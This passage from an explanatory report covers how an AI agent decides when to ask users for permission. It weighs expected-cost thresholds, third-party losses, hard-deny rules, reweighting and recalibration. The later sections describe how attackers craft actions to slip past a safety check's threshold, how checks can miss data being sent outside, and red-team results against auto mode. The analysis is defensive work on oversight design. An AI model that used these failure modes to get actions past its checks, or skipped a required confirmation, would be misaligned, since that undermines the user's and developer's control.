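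Even this range can be narrow enough to make a decision. Asking about all 505 severe-type actions costs $1,010 and prevents five severe losses, so it is better than never asking about them if a severe loss exceeds $202. Before adopting the setting, it would help to show users what their answers lead to, such as the questions and mistakes to expect in a typical week, because they may find that easier to judge than an abstract ratio.

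### Who pays for each error

Every question interrupts the user, but the losses from missed escalations may fall on other people. A ratio based on users' answers will leave out these losses unless the developer asks about them explicitly, and even then users may undervalue them.

Developers face a similar bias in their own figures. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The comparison isn't randomised, but it shows how easily companies can count the benefit of fewer interruptions. Few can count outsiders' losses in the same way. For actions that mainly put third parties at risk, it therefore makes sense for someone other than the user, such as a privacy officer or a regulator, to set the cap on misses.

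### Actions that need permission whatever the risk

Some people would reject this calculation for certain actions. They would say an agent shouldn't move a client's savings without permission, even if it would almost certainly do so correctly, because the money belongs to the client. Similarly, an employee who signs a contract without authority has done something wrong even if the contract turns out well.

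Some products already have rules of this kind. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside destinations. The safety check should never approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add rules that apply even when their own users request the action. OpenAI puts its configurable confirmation policy in the system message, so it can change the rules quickly without retraining the model.

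A defender of expected cost can reply that such rules work as constraints. The developer first specifies the actions that always require permission, then minimises expected cost over the rest. The office agent's severe tier already works this way. Its rule adds 500 needless questions, which cost 10 cents per task, and applies even to a transfer the agent considers perfectly safe. Rahman and colleagues show that as a category's risk budget shrinks to zero, their method becomes a rule that blocks everything its detector flags.

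This reply shows that rules and costs can coexist, but it doesn't explain which actions should need permission. Expected cost can measure how much a rule costs, but the reason for the rule may be ownership or consent. Broad rules can be expensive. Requiring the office agent to ask before each of its 20,000 payments and outgoing emails would cost $4 per task and give the user 20,000 prompts to approve. The case for a rule is strongest when it covers few actions and the person affected would object to not being asked.

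A practical argument for rules is that few developers have enough data to show that a risk is below the threshold for severe losses. Always asking may therefore be the better policy even for someone who cares only about expected cost.

A rule is absolute only if the system enforces it without relying on a model's judgement, as a payment system does when it requires the user's fingerprint. A model that is supposed to ask for confirmation sometimes doesn't, and a hard deny can fail if the safety check doesn't recognise that a command sends data outside.

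### When models, tasks or attackers change

Every method in this section uses past cases to set a threshold for future ones, which may differ. A new model may estimate risk differently, a new tool may allow larger losses, and attackers look for harmful actions that the current threshold lets through. Attackers are the hardest problem for conformal methods, because they choose actions to get past the threshold, which makes future cases systematically different from past ones.

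If the developer knows how the mix of work has changed, reweighting the calibration data can help. Feng and colleagues propose weighting each case by its app's share of actual use divided by that app's share of the calibration data. If banking apps make up 2% of the calibration cases but 10% of a user's activity, each banking case gets a weight of five. They limit very large weights so that a few cases don't determine the threshold. Reweighting corrects for an increase in banking activity, but not for a new kind of fraud within banking.

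For cases that change in unknown ways, Rahman and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most the original budget plus the total variation distance, which measures how much the old and new cases differ. If at most 5% of actions are of a new kind, the expected loss under a 2% budget could be as high as 7%. The bound is of little use unless the developer knows how much has changed.

In their experiments, when attackers stopped leaving the malicious value word for word in the text the agent read, a single threshold set on the old attacks let through an average of 4.8% of wrong targets, and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating with separate thresholds for each kind of detail reduced the average to 0.04%, but the system also blocked or changed 84% of harmless details because the scores had become almost uninformative. A sharp rise in questions after recalibration is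 therefore a sign that the risk model needs replacing.

Strengthening a safety check can also create new misses. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Developers should therefore repeat old tests along with new ones. In another evaluation, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, so attacks designed for the newer models could do better.

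For the office agent, a model update matters most in the serious tier. In the severe tier, the agent asks about every action regardless of its risk score, and an update won't change that if software enforces the rule. But if recall on serious-type actions fell from 95% to 60%, expected harm would rise by about $3.30 per task. A test on 50 harmful serious-type actions would almost certainly detect a drop that large. Until the results are in, the developer can have the agent ask about every serious-type action, at an extra cost of $1.53 per task.
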